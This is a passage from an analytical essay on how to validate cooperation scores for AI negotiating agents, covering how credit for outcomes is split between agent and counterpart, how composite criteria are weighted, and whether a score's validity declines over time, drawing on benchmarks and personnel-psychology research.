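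A correlation between an agent's test score and its conduct on the job is good evidence of a stable tendency if the job involves new counterparts, new wording and real stakes, and the agent has no sign that anyone is testing it. If the prompt, counterpart and kind of trade are the same as in the test, the correlation shows little more than the test's reliability.

Even a stable tendency may not predict results. Suppose a score correlates .80 with promise-keeping at work, and promise-keeping correlates .30 with joint surplus. If the score is related to surplus only through promise-keeping, the two correlate .80 × .30, or .24. Without that assumption, the possible range is

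.24 ± √((1 − .80²)(1 − .30²)) = .24 ± .57

The score's correlation with surplus could therefore be anywhere from −.33 to .81, and the only way to find the actual value is to measure surplus too.

### Deciding between conduct and results

Whether to judge conduct or results depends partly on how much of the result an agent controls. If an agent works alone on a program, good tests of the program are enough. In a negotiation, the counterpart may affect the result as much as the agent does, so it is fairer to judge the agent by its conduct unless researchers can separate the two contributions statistically.

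Whether to judge conduct directly also depends on whether people value it for its own sake. Lies and broken promises wrong a counterpart even if they don't reduce the surplus, so they belong in the ultimate criterion. Politeness, frequent messages and reliance on teammates are valuable mainly for what they are supposed to achieve. Before using these as criteria, researchers should show that they improve results, preferably by changing one of them while keeping the model, task and counterparts the same.

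When Yadav and colleagues had the system answer every request for help, o3's team completed far more tasks. This is a good reason to count unanswered requests, at least in that task.

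## How much of an outcome belongs to the agent and how much to its counterpart

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of an exchange, so they could see what the other side contributed. Researchers rarely have that option in real dealings. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent reach an excellent deal, anyone validating a cooperation score has to decide how much credit each agent should get.

Some researchers think they can divide a joint outcome into individual contributions. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) randomly assigned each person to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people's teams consistently beat the prediction. These "team players" scored higher on a test of social intelligence but had about the same IQ as everyone else.

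Others think cooperation is a property of the pair. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, notes that personal characteristics have predicted negotiation results rather weakly, and argues that theories should give the pair a prominent place because every negotiation requires two parties. *CoopEval* similarly holds that in games where interests partly conflict, we can measure an AI agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents.

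### How the better agent can look worse

Suppose agents A and B both deal with counterparts C1 and C2. The table shows what each agent gains for its principal.

| | Gain with C1 | Gain with C2 | Share of dealings with C1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 30 | 20% | 34 |
| Agent B | 40 | 20 | 80% | 36 |

Agent A gains 10 more than agent B with either counterpart, but B has the higher average because it mostly meets the easier counterpart. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A company could easily cause it by giving its most trusted agent the most difficult customers, and an accurate cooperation score would then look inaccurate in a validation study that used average gains.

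### The social relations model

Part of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers can measure. The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model for this purpose in the late 1970s, originally to study how people see each other. Kenny (2021) explains it with the example of how much Mary likes her little lamb. This depends on how much she likes lambs in general, how much others like this lamb, and how much she particularly likes it. For agents, the model is:

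outcome = mean + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect + error

- The actor effect is how much better or worse than average an agent does across all its counterparts.
- The partner effect is how much better or worse than average others do when they deal with a given counterpart.
- The relationship effect is how far the result of one pairing departs from what the actor and partner effects predict.
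- Error is whatever changes when the same two agents repeat the same dealing.

In the example, the mean of the four gains is 35. The actor effects are +5 for A and −5 for B, and the partner effects are +10 for C1 and −10 for C2. Adding these effects to the mean gives every gain exactly (A's gain with C1 is 35 + 5 + 10 = 50), so there are no relationship effects. Suppose instead that A had gained 50 with C1 and 20 with C2, and B had gained 40 and 30. Both would then average 35 and have an actor effect of zero, but A would be the better choice for dealing with C1 and B for dealing with C2.

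To estimate these effects, researchers need agents that share counterparts. In a round robin, every agent in a group deals with every other. In a block design, every agent in one group deals with every agent in another, which suits a market with separate buyers and sellers. Each pair also has to meet more than once, or researchers can't separate the relationship effect from error.

Kenny points out that the model can't be used when each person belongs to only one pair, as in most marriages. Many tests of AI agents have this limitation because they pair each agent with copies of itself, as Erdogan and colleagues mostly did. A good result may then mean that the agent works well with everyone or only with itself. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that seven models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when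 the other player's choices were correlated with theirs. The models apparently cooperated because they expected the other player to choose as they did. Games between copies may therefore overstate how much a model cooperates with agents that reason differently.

How much the agent and its counterpart each affect the outcome depends on the activity. In an analysis of golf scores in UConn slides (2023), the golfer accounted for 68.7% of the variance and the playing partner for 0.1%. A counterpart in a negotiation has more control over the outcome than a playing partner does, because it can refuse the deal.

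### One figure for two agents

The model works best with a separate outcome for each side, such as each party's gain. Joint surplus gives only one figure per deal. Suppose the average surplus is 40 and one pair achieves 60. The extra 20 could come from the buyer's agent, the seller's agent, both, or a good fit between two ordinary agents. Recording the 60 as 30 for each side adds no information.

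Results from other pairings can help separate the two agents' contributions. Suppose A and B achieve a surplus of 60 together, A and D achieve 50, and B and D achieve 30. If each surplus is the sum of two individual contributions, A contributes 40, B 20 and D 10. But three contributions can always fit three results, so this calculation can't reveal a relationship effect. Four agents form six pairs, which leaves two extra results to check whether individual contributions are enough to explain the surpluses.

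Even with many pairings, joint surplus doesn't show who benefits from an agent's contribution. That contribution is the sum of the agent's actor effect (what it adds to its principal's gain) and its partner effect (what it adds to its counterpart's gain). An agent with an actor effect of +15 and a partner effect of −5 adds 10 to the surplus, and so does one with effects of +2 and +8, but a counterpart would much rather deal with the second agent.

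Researchers who want to measure cooperation should therefore record each side's gain and report both effects. The partner effect alone would be a poor criterion, because an agent can score well on it by giving things away. Claudius, a shopkeeping agent, presumably raised its partner effect when it gave away a tungsten cube.

### What studies of human negotiators found

Elfenbein and colleagues applied the model to negotiation in 2008. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes the study, in which nearly 150 MBA students formed groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other group member, in a different exercise each time, and received scores for claiming and creating value. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

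Each pair met only once, so the other 54% combines the relationship effect with luck and with whatever difference the exercise made. Having the same people repeat a negotiation wouldn't separate these three influences, because they would remember the first one.

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins to separate the effects of individuals from the effects of pairings. According to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018), they recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. Four people negotiated over fictional furniture in one tent, while their twins held the same series of negotiations with one another in a second tent. If two people reached an unusual price and their twins did too, the pairing was probably responsible. Pairings explained more of the variation in economic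 results than individual differences did. For people's feelings about the negotiations, individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as pairings did.

The studies used different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the figure of 46%. The twins only divided a fixed amount, whereas the students could also create value. Shares of variance also depend on how much the participants differ, so researchers can't apply either study's figure to AI agents. The twin study may understate the effect of pairings, since twins are similar but not identical.

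AI agents are much better suited to this method than twins. Researchers can run the same negotiation between two agents a hundred times, each time with fresh copies that have no memory of earlier dealings.

Conduct may be easier to attribute than economic results. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, coded a wide range of behaviour in round robins of four people. They found extensive actor effects, moderate partner effects, and a tendency for the two people in a pair to behave alike. The actor effects support judging agents by their conduct when their counterparts differ. But because pairs tend to behave alike, an agent's rate of threats, for example, may partly reflect how often others threaten it.

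### Giving agents comparable counterparts

Random assignment prevents the reversal in the example. If A and B each met C1 and C2 at random with equal probability, their expected averages would be 40 and 30. The chance mix of counterparts would still give the difference between their observed averages a standard error of about 3 with 20 dealings per agent, and about 1.4 with 100. A marketplace could assign some dealings at random, but people usually want to choose whom they deal with. Elfenbein lists this mutual selection among the ways individual differences affect negotiations.

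A full round robin removes chance from the choice of counterparts. For MIT's negotiation competition, described in Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 253 participants were invited to write instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent then negotiated with every other, about 120,000 negotiations in total. The researchers had estimated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent would usually be enough for the same agent to win at least 95% of simulated competitions.

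The warmer agents' advantage came mainly from reaching more deals, since they claimed less value in the deals they closed. The regressions behind these findings include the agent's warmth and dominance but no term for the counterpart. Leaving it out shouldn't bias the comparison much, since all the agents faced nearly the same opponents. But the regressions don't measure how much of each result was due to the counterpart, which data from a round robin could show.

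A fixed panel requires fewer negotiations because a new agent meets the same few counterparts as every other agent, instead of being paired with all the others. Melting Pot, a set of test environments from DeepMind, places learning agents among fixed background populations. The 2024 Concordia contest did something similar with language-model agents in social dilemmas.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether AI agents can stand in for varied human partners. They had 249 people each lead six human teams and solve six puzzles with AI followers. Each of a leader's three followers held different clues, so the leader had to ask questions to get them. Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at .67 with their scores with people, or .81 after correction for unreliability. When the researchers controlled for the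 leaders' intelligence, typing speed and individual skill at these puzzles, the correlations were .52 and .69.

These figures are high, but both tests used the same kind of puzzle, and the leaders tested were human. Leaders who expressed more positive feelings did better with human teams but not with AI teams. Because the AI followers didn't respond to this quality, a panel of them can't measure it.

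Results also depend on which partners are on the panel. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game with contracts, the model Qwen-30B did second best when all six models were equally common, but ended up second worst in a simulation where models that earned more became more common. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent with 7 billion parameters consistently did better with larger partners, while one with 3 billion did not. A panel of small partners would probably understate the difference between the two agents.

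Researchers should therefore publish results for each panel member, so that users can weight them by how often they expect to meet each counterpart. In the original example, the weights don't affect the ranking because A leads by 10 with both counterparts. In the version with relationship effects, A is the better choice only for a company that meets C1 in more than half of its dealings.

### Dividing the credit afterwards

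A company that already has logs can adjust for counterparts with a two-way fixed-effects regression. The regression estimates one effect for each agent and one for each counterpart, essentially by comparing agents that met the same counterpart. In the original example, it would compare 50 with 40 and 30 with 20, and correctly put A ahead by 10.

Separating an agent's effect from its counterpart's requires agents to have counterparts in common. If A had met only C1 and B only C2, the log would record gains of 50 and 20, and we couldn't tell whether the agents or the counterparts caused the difference. An indirect link can be enough. If A and B both met C2, and B and E both met C3, the regression can compare A with E through B, although errors accumulate along the chain. Labour economists face the same problem when they separate workers' effects on pay from employers' effects, and they rely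 on workers who change employers for these links.

The basic regression also has no relationship effect, a term for how unusually well or badly a particular agent and counterpart work together. If a marketplace sends agents to counterparts that suit them, the agents' estimated effects may partly reflect good matching. If a counterpart switches to a new model halfway through the log, the regression should treat it as two counterparts.

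Shapley values, from game theory, divide a total among those who produced it. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. In a two-party deal worth 40, whichever party joins last adds the full 40, so each has a Shapley value of 20 however well or badly it behaved. To get a more useful answer, a researcher can replace an agent with a standard one instead of removing it.

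| | Standard seller | Seller's agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buyer | 20 | 30 |
| Buyer's agent A | 40 | 60 |

A adds 20 to the surplus when the seller is standard and 30 when the seller is B, so its Shapley value is 25. B adds 10 when the buyer is standard and 20 when the buyer is A, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40, the full improvement over two standard agents. But with standard partners, A and B add only 20 and 10. The remaining 10 appears only when they work together, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible. Anyone who thinks that cooperation belongs to the pair would say that this 10 can't be divided.

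Shapley values prevent double counting, and in the earlier example of two colluding sellers they would assign each seller 70 of the buyers' loss of 140. However, the method needs a result for every combination of real and standard agents. For a team of ten, that means 1,024 combinations. Researchers can run all of these in a simulation, but a company's logs will never contain them all.

### Instructions and software

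An agent's actor effect reflects its model, its principal's instructions and its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. It divided the variance in scores much as the social relations model does, with the harness in place of the counterpart. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and no harness was best for every model and task. These tasks didn't test cooperation, so the share could be quite different in negotiations.

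In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so lasting differences between agents came from their instructions. In Project Deal and Project Swap, the model mattered more than the instructions. These findings are compatible because the competition didn't vary the model, so differences between models couldn't affect its results. People competing for a prize may also have written more varied instructions than Anthropic's employees gave their agents.

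Za and colleagues found that identical instructions about rationality had opposite effects on different model families. The size of the payoffs in a game can also affect models differently. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared cooperation rates at different payoff scales. The average effect of scale was small, but its interaction with the model explained several times as much variance. With English prompts, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate, measured from 0 to 1, varied by 0.855 between scales. With Arabic prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's varied by 0.080.

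A cooperation score should therefore describe whatever its users are choosing between. A company that buys a finished agent needs a score for the model, instructions and harness together. A developer who publishes a score for a model alone should test it in several set-ups and report how much the results vary.

### What a large relationship effect would mean for a single score

An agent's single cooperation score is the same whoever its counterpart is, so it can't predict relationship effects. These effects limit the score's validity coefficient even if the score measures the actor effect perfectly. The highest possible coefficient is the square root of the actor effect's share of the variance in the outcome the study uses. If the actor effect accounts for 20% of that variance, the partner effect for 20%, the relationship effect for 30% and error for 30%, the highest possible coefficient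 is √0.20, or about 0.45.

| Outcome for each agent | Highest possible coefficient |
|---|---|
| One dealing with a random counterpart | .45 |
| Average of 20 dealings with one random counterpart | .53 |
| Average of 20 dealings, each with a different random counterpart | .91 |
| Average of 20 dealings, one with each member of a fixed panel | .93 |

Repeating an interaction with the same counterpart does little to isolate the agent's effect on the outcome, because it averages out only the error. Using many counterparts also averages out the partner and relationship effects, and using the same panel of counterparts for every agent removes the partner effect entirely from comparisons between agents.

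A coefficient of .93 could mislead a company that deals mostly with one large supplier. In this example, the correlation between a perfect score and the agents' true results with that supplier would be only √(20/50), or .63.

Relationship effects could grow as some agents become better at adapting to others. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, had a language model rate its partner's warmth and competence after each round of a game and use the ratings to choose its next move. In a game that rewards coordination, this cut the gap between its payoff and the best possible payoff from 65% to 15%. If only some agents adapt in this way, their advantage over the rest will depend on the counterpart, which makes it a relationship effect. The differences in agents' results would mostly be partner effects if they all adapted in the same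 way.

To measure the relationship effect, researchers could have each of 12 agents negotiate as buyer and as seller with all 12, including a copy of itself, for a total of 144 pairings. With ten scenarios repeated three times each, the study would need 4,320 negotiations, a small fraction of the number in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. Every negotiation would use fresh copies of the agents, so that no memories carry over, and the same instructions and harness. The repeats would separate relationship effects from error, and the different scenarios would show whether two agents that suit each other in one kind of deal also do so in another. *CoopEval* has already run every match-up of six models in its games, though with only three repeats of each combination.

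If the relationship effect proved small, one score would be enough for most purposes. If it were large but depended mostly on a few traits of the counterpart, such as its ability or how readily it concedes, developers could publish a score for each type of counterpart. Otherwise, a company would have to test agents against the counterparts it meets. This might not take long, since Za and colleagues needed only 5 to 10 scenarios per model to predict, on average, about half of the variance in its behaviour in new scenarios.

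## One combined criterion or several separate ones

Testing agents against the right counterparts doesn't settle which agent to choose, because each agent still has several outcomes. Suppose a company has tested some models and narrowed the choice to two, P and Q. The table gives their results in standard deviations above or below the average of all the models tested. Higher is better in every row.

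| Outcome | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus | +1 | 0 |
| Counterpart's share | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Freedom from third-party harm | −1 | +0.5 |

A composite criterion is one number formed by weighting the outcomes and adding them. If each outcome has a weight of one third, P gets −0.17 and Q gets 0.33. If joint surplus has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, P gets 0.65 and Q gets 0.10. If the other two outcomes share the remaining weight equally, P scores higher than Q whenever the weight on joint surplus is above 5/9, or about 0.56. More testing would make the figures in the table more precise, but it wouldn't show which weights are right.

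### The argument in personnel psychology

Dailey (1990), in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*, traces the case for combining outcomes to Toops, who insisted in 1944 that everyone in a validation study needs a single, general success score. Brogden and Taylor added in 1950 that the score should measure what a person contributes to the organisation's overall efficiency, in dollars if possible. A company that has to pick one model can't have P's surplus with Q's record on harm. Anyone who picks a model from the three rows has weighted them, if only in their head. A composite at least makes the weights visible and applies them to every model in the same way.

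Dunnette argued in 1963 for keeping criteria separate, because success at a job has several parts that may be only weakly related. Adding them up can produce a number that nobody can interpret. The psychologist Raymond Cattell compared this to saying that ten men and two bottles of beer add up to the same total as two men and ten bottles.

A composite can also hide what a test predicts. Suppose a cooperation score correlates +0.4 with task success and −0.4 with freedom from third-party harm, and the two outcomes are unrelated to each other. The score then has zero correlation with the equally weighted sum of the standardised outcomes. A researcher who reported only that figure would call the test useless, although it predicts both outcomes moderately well. With weights of 0.8 on task success and 0.2 on freedom from harm, the correlation becomes +0.29, and swapping the weights makes it −0.29.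 In Kumar and colleagues' study, the coefficients for the game scores changed sign from one outcome to another, so they could also partly cancel out in a composite.

### When the weights matter

How much the weights in a combined criterion matter depends on how the outcomes correlate. For example, one composite might weight two standardised outcomes 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse those weights. If the outcomes correlate .8, the composites correlate .92, so the choice of weights hardly matters. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, the composites correlate .47. If the outcomes correlate −.5, the composites correlate −.04, and the two sets of weights produce practically unrelated rankings.

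In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on eight dimensions of teamwork, such as sharing information and reporting misconduct. In each of the 240 tasks, a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, and its overall score is the plain average of its scores on the eight dimensions.

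Seven of the dimensions each correlate at least .84 with the overall score, so models that are good at one tend to be good at the others, which supports combining them. But scores for handling conflict correlate about −.36 with the sum of the other seven, and the best model at handling conflict, Nemotron 3 Ultra, is second worst overall. With only 18 models, the negative correlation could easily be chance, but it would still be hard to argue that handling conflict belongs to the same general ability. All eight dimensions concern how an agent treats its team. Joint surplus and freedom from third-party harm may be much less closely related to each other, since agents can increase their gains by harming outsiders.

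### A compromise, and whether it works for agents

Schmidt and Kaplan proposed in 1971 that researchers combine the outcomes, even unrelated ones, when they need to make a decision, and analyse each outcome separately when they want to understand what a test predicts.

Dailey tried this with 157 bank tellers who took a test of handling money and making change. The five criteria were cash overages, cash shortages, the number of such errors, customer complaints and supervisors' ratings. Lower scores were better on all five, so a good test should have negative coefficients.

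| Criterion | Validity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cash overages | .02 |
| Cash shortages | .05 |
| Number of errors | −.14 |
| Customer complaints | −.11 |
| Supervisor's rating | −.27 |
| Composite with equal weights | −.16 |
| Composite with experts' weights | −.13 |
| Composite favouring criteria that overlap | −.03 |
| Composite favouring criteria that stand apart | −.22 |

The test looks either worthless or modestly useful, depending on the composite. The separate coefficients show that it mostly predicted supervisors' ratings, so it did best against the composite that gave more weight to those ratings and less to the cash amounts.

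Such swings also occur beyond bank tellers. Murphy and Shiarella (1997), in *Implications of the multidimensional nature of job performance*, simulated selection with tests of ability and personality, varying the weights on both the tests and the parts of job performance. The 95% interval for the validity of the whole set of tests ran from .20 to .78, and the weights on the parts of performance accounted for 34% of the variation in validity.

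To work for AI agents, Schmidt and Kaplan's compromise needs to let each user of the score form their own composite. Brogden and Taylor had in mind a single employer that would gain or lose from everything a worker did. A cooperative agent's actions affect its principal, its counterparts and outsiders, who would weight the outcomes differently. A company buying an agent, a marketplace deciding which agents to admit and a regulator would each need a different composite, so a single published one would suit few users.

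Publishing the separate results lets all of them make their own. A reader who knows how a test correlates with each standardised outcome, and how the outcomes correlate with each other, can calculate its correlation with any weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢrᵢ / √(Σ Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on outcome i, rᵢ is the test's correlation with it, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between outcomes i and j (1 when i and j are the same). For the tellers, the five values of rᵢ add up to −.45, and the 25 values of ρᵢⱼ add up to 8.08. Dividing −.45 by √8.08 gives −.16, the test's correlation with the equally weighted composite. Nobody can recover the five separate correlations from −.16, so researchers should publish them, along with the correlations among outcomes, and let whoever has a decision to make combine them.

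### Stated and effective weights

An outcome's stated weight can differ greatly from its effective weight, which is the share of the composite's variance that it accounts for:

effective weight = stated weight × covariance with the composite / variance of the composite

Suppose two uncorrelated outcomes each have a stated weight of one half, but one has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 10. Their variances are 900 and 100, so their effective weights (their shares of the composite's variance) are 90% and 10%. Agents' rankings on the composite therefore depend mostly on the first outcome.

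Each dimension in Wu and colleagues' benchmark has a stated weight of 12.5%. The effective weights below follow from the 18 models' scores.

| Dimension | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Taking initiative | 0 to 87 | 21% |
| Sharing and seeking information | 9 to 94 | 21% |
| Taking over another model's work | 7 to 98 | 16% |
| Keeping the team on track | 22 to 94 | 12% |
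| Emotional intelligence | 2 to 56 | 12% |
| Reporting misconduct | 38 to 100 | 11% |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | 56 to 98 | 9% |
| Handling conflict | 7 to 53 | −3% |

Initiative and information sharing together have more than twice the effective weight of reporting misconduct and resisting unsafe pressure. Handling conflict has a negative effective weight because models that are better at it tend to have slightly lower overall scores. Including it can still change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 76.6 to 76.5, but GPT-6 Astra would lead by 85.1 to 83.3 if handling conflict were left out of the score.

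Effective weights also depend on which agents are compared. The five models that Wu and colleagues call frontier models all scored 100 for reporting misconduct, so that dimension has no effective weight among them. The dimension still matters because a new model that hid misconduct would lose points.

A common remedy is to standardise the outcomes before adding them, as in the example of P and Q, but this can exaggerate trivial differences. If the agents' rates of deception all lie between 0.1% and 0.3%, standardising gives those rates as much spread as surpluses that differ widely. Adding or removing an agent also changes every standardised score, and could reverse the order of two others. Standardising doesn't remove the effect of overlap either. In Dailey's study, cash overages and shortages correlated .94, so together they accounted for about 53% of the equally weighted composite's variance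 instead of 40%.

### Ways of setting the weights

If every outcome is measured in money, the weights are obvious and the outcomes don't need standardising, because an outcome that varies by more dollars should have more influence. Net surplus works this way, giving a dollar of harm to a neighbour the same weight as a dollar of gain to the parties. But it ignores how the parties divide the surplus. Many outcomes, such as being lied to, also have no obvious price. Even for ordinary jobs, *Estimates of the Dollar Value of Employee Output in Utility Analyses* (1992) found evidence of bias in a method for estimating what different levels of performance are worth. Gottfredson doubted that organisations could express every difference between criteria in dollars, and thought that rating the importance of each difference would probably be enough.

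Such ratings usually come from expert judgment. Nagle, who reviewed the methods in 1953, called it the only defensible one, because relevance is a matter of judgment. Dailey asked six bank supervisors to divide 100 points among the five criteria. The composite based on their weights shared 94% of its variance with the equally weighted one, so their weights made little difference in that case. For a cooperation score, the harder problem is choosing the experts. A panel of sellers would probably put less weight on the counterpart's share than a panel of buyers would.

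Researchers could instead ask a language model for the weights. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents in repeated negotiations reported how much weight they gave to different considerations when deciding whom to trust. They gave consistency between 38% and 62%, depending on the model and its instructions, and never gave obstruction more than 5%. The paper cautions that these reported weights may not reflect what determined the agents' judgments.

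Statistical methods can set the weights without anyone's judgment, but those weights don't measure how much each outcome matters. Some methods give more weight to outcomes that overlap with the rest, so they would give little to an outcome as distinctive as handling conflict. Others choose the weights that maximise the composite's correlation with the test. Nagle regarded this as backwards, because the criterion should be the standard for judging the test. In the example with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4, this method would give the outcomes weights of +1 and −1. The validity coefficient would rise from zero to .57, but agents would score lower on the composite for avoiding harm to third parties.

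All these methods let a large enough gain on one outcome make up for a failure on another, but minimum thresholds don't. If the company required a score of at least −0.5 on freedom from third-party harm, P would fail however much surplus it produced. Ideally the threshold would be an absolute level of harm, because otherwise an agent could pass just by being compared with worse ones.

Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes a similar choice in hiring, where applicants need either a high total across several tests or a passing score on each test in turn. Totals often use more of the information and lead to better expected performance, while hurdles save money because fewer applicants take the expensive tests. Hurdles also magnify measurement error, since an agent that deserves to pass and has a 90% chance of clearing each of four independent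 hurdles has only a 66% chance of clearing them all. Hurdles therefore make most sense for the few outcomes, such as fraud, that gains elsewhere should not offset, with a composite score to rank the agents that pass.

### How recent benchmarks combine outcomes

GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a fishery, measures welfare, fairness and damage to a common resource. The remaining fish double after each month's catch, up to a limit, and the stock collapses if the agents take too many. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) combined GovSim's five measures into one score. They gave a weight of 2/8 each to how long the stock survived, how often it lasted the full year and how rarely agents overfished, and 1/8 each to the agents' total gain and the equality of their gains. They gave the first three more weight because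 they considered them direct measures of sustainability.

With these weights, inequality has little effect on the combined score. Suppose three agents together take half the stock every month, the most they can take without shrinking it. If one agent takes the whole catch instead of sharing it equally, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rises from 0 to 2/3. The combined score falls by 2/3 × 1/8, or about 8 points out of 100. Such a small drop may be acceptable in a study of sustainability, but it makes the score a poor criterion for an agent's fairness.

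Multiplying outcomes is meant to prevent such trade-offs. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability. Efficiency was the return on the cost of the work, and fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The researchers multiplied the two so that a model couldn't score well by maximising one and ignoring the other. Yet a simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients scored 31.2, more than any of the language models, with a fairness of only 0.25. (A rule that favoured equality scored 36.5.) A product stays the same when one factor halves and the other doubles, so it can't replace a minimum threshold for each outcome.

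Sometimes the choice of formula for combining payoffs makes little difference. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple two-player games. It compares the sum of the players' payoffs, the lower of the two payoffs, and the product of the players' gains over their worst outcomes. All three gave the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios, so the main results use only the sum. Similarly, *From Chats to Markets* (2026) ranked models as negotiators by its own score and by the sum, product and minimum of the two sides' gains. Only nearly tied models changed places.

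But these formulas combine only the two parties' gains, so they leave out any loss to a neighbour. Cobben and colleagues also used only symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs. The formulas would probably disagree more often if the parties had unequal positions.

### The cost of keeping outcomes separate

With more criteria, a worthless test has more chances to look valid. *Three Sources of Criterion Variance* (1972) objected that using several criteria only multiplies the problem. If a score is unrelated to all of eight independent outcomes, and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With six game scores and three outcomes, the chance across the 18 correlations rises to 60%, and a developer could then publish only a significant one.

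A stricter significance level reduces this risk but makes a study more likely to miss real relationships. Suppose the true correlation is .40 and a study has 41 models. The chance of detecting the correlation is about 74% at the 5% level but about 45% if the researcher divides the 5% among eight outcomes.

A researcher can avoid most of this loss by naming one primary outcome before collecting the data, testing it at the full 5% level, and treating the others as exploratory. The primary outcome can be a composite as long as its weights are also fixed in advance. Otherwise, the researcher can try different weights until one set gives the result they want. Two of Dailey's four composites gave statistically significant results and two didn't, so someone who tried all four could have reported whichever suited them.

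The other outcomes still belong in the report, particularly harms. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports agents' total reward, equality and shares of the work separately because a single number can mask severe inequality. Yadav and colleagues also kept five measures separate in their information-sharing task. One was the number of messages agents sent per completed task. This measure would be hard to include in a composite because a low number could mean either that the agents were efficient or that they communicated too little, so it is unclear whether its weight should be positive or negative.

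## Immediate results or the long run of a relationship

The outcomes in a composite can be measured at different times. A log records the seller's gain as soon as a deal closes and a late delivery within days, but the buyer may take months to find out that others charge less. Anyone validating a cooperation score therefore has to decide how long to wait before measuring outcomes.

Thorndike's classification of criteria addresses this choice by separating immediate from intermediate criteria. The Adjutant General's Office defines an immediate criterion as the first measure to become available, while other partial measures arrive later in training or on the job. It defines an intermediate criterion as one linked by reasoning or data to the ultimate criterion, which nobody can measure in full. For a seller's agent, the gain on the first deal is an immediate criterion, and whether the buyer comes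 back over the next year is an intermediate one.

An early outcome can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to a later one. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the US Army Air Forces sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training during the Second World War regardless of their aptitude scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest. Navy psychologists then sought a measure closer to combat by asking 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. None of the tests that predicted success in training predicted these nominations "to any marked degree", and the Army's tests predicted its own measures of combat performance no better.

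The tests may have been somewhat better than this suggests. Men who reached combat had already passed selection and training, so they differed less from one another than the original applicants did, which tends to lower a correlation. The nominations may also have reflected popularity. A company that uses only its high-scoring agents will have the same problem of reduced variation when it checks their long-run results.

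### Whether rankings change with time

Ghiselli (1956), in *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, used the term "dynamic dimensionality" for changes in criterion performance over time. A test's validity coefficient stays the same if every worker improves by the same amount, but changes if some workers overtake others.

Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985), in *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria*, doubted that people's performance rankings change much over time. Studies had found that tests predicted later performance less well, but Barrett et al. attributed the decline to statistical artefacts. Later performance might be harder to measure reliably, or might vary less from person to person, and either could lower the correlation between test scores and performance without any real change in ranking.

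*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) collected 54 sequences in which researchers had correlated a test with performance on at least three occasions. Validity fell in 44 of them, and the average decline across all 54 was .15. The two corrections for artefacts usually made the decline steeper, though sceptics had expected the opposite. With both corrections, the average decline was .60, but that figure is hard to believe because only 14 sequences had enough data for both, and validity fell by 1.21 in one of those. Most studies also didn't report reliability, so Hulin and colleagues usually estimated it from the correlation between neighbouring measurements. This treats real changes in ranking as measurement error and can make the correction too large.

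In *The Implications for Personnel-Selection of Apparent Declines in Predictive Validities Over Time*, Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992) replied that few of these studies tested selection methods in real workplaces, and that Hulin and colleagues had left out much relevant data. Some of the sequences lasted only minutes. A later analysis of about 10,000 people in 31 US military occupations found that a general ability test predicted job performance about equally well at different levels of experience. So the evidence doesn't support a rule that all tests lose validity over time.

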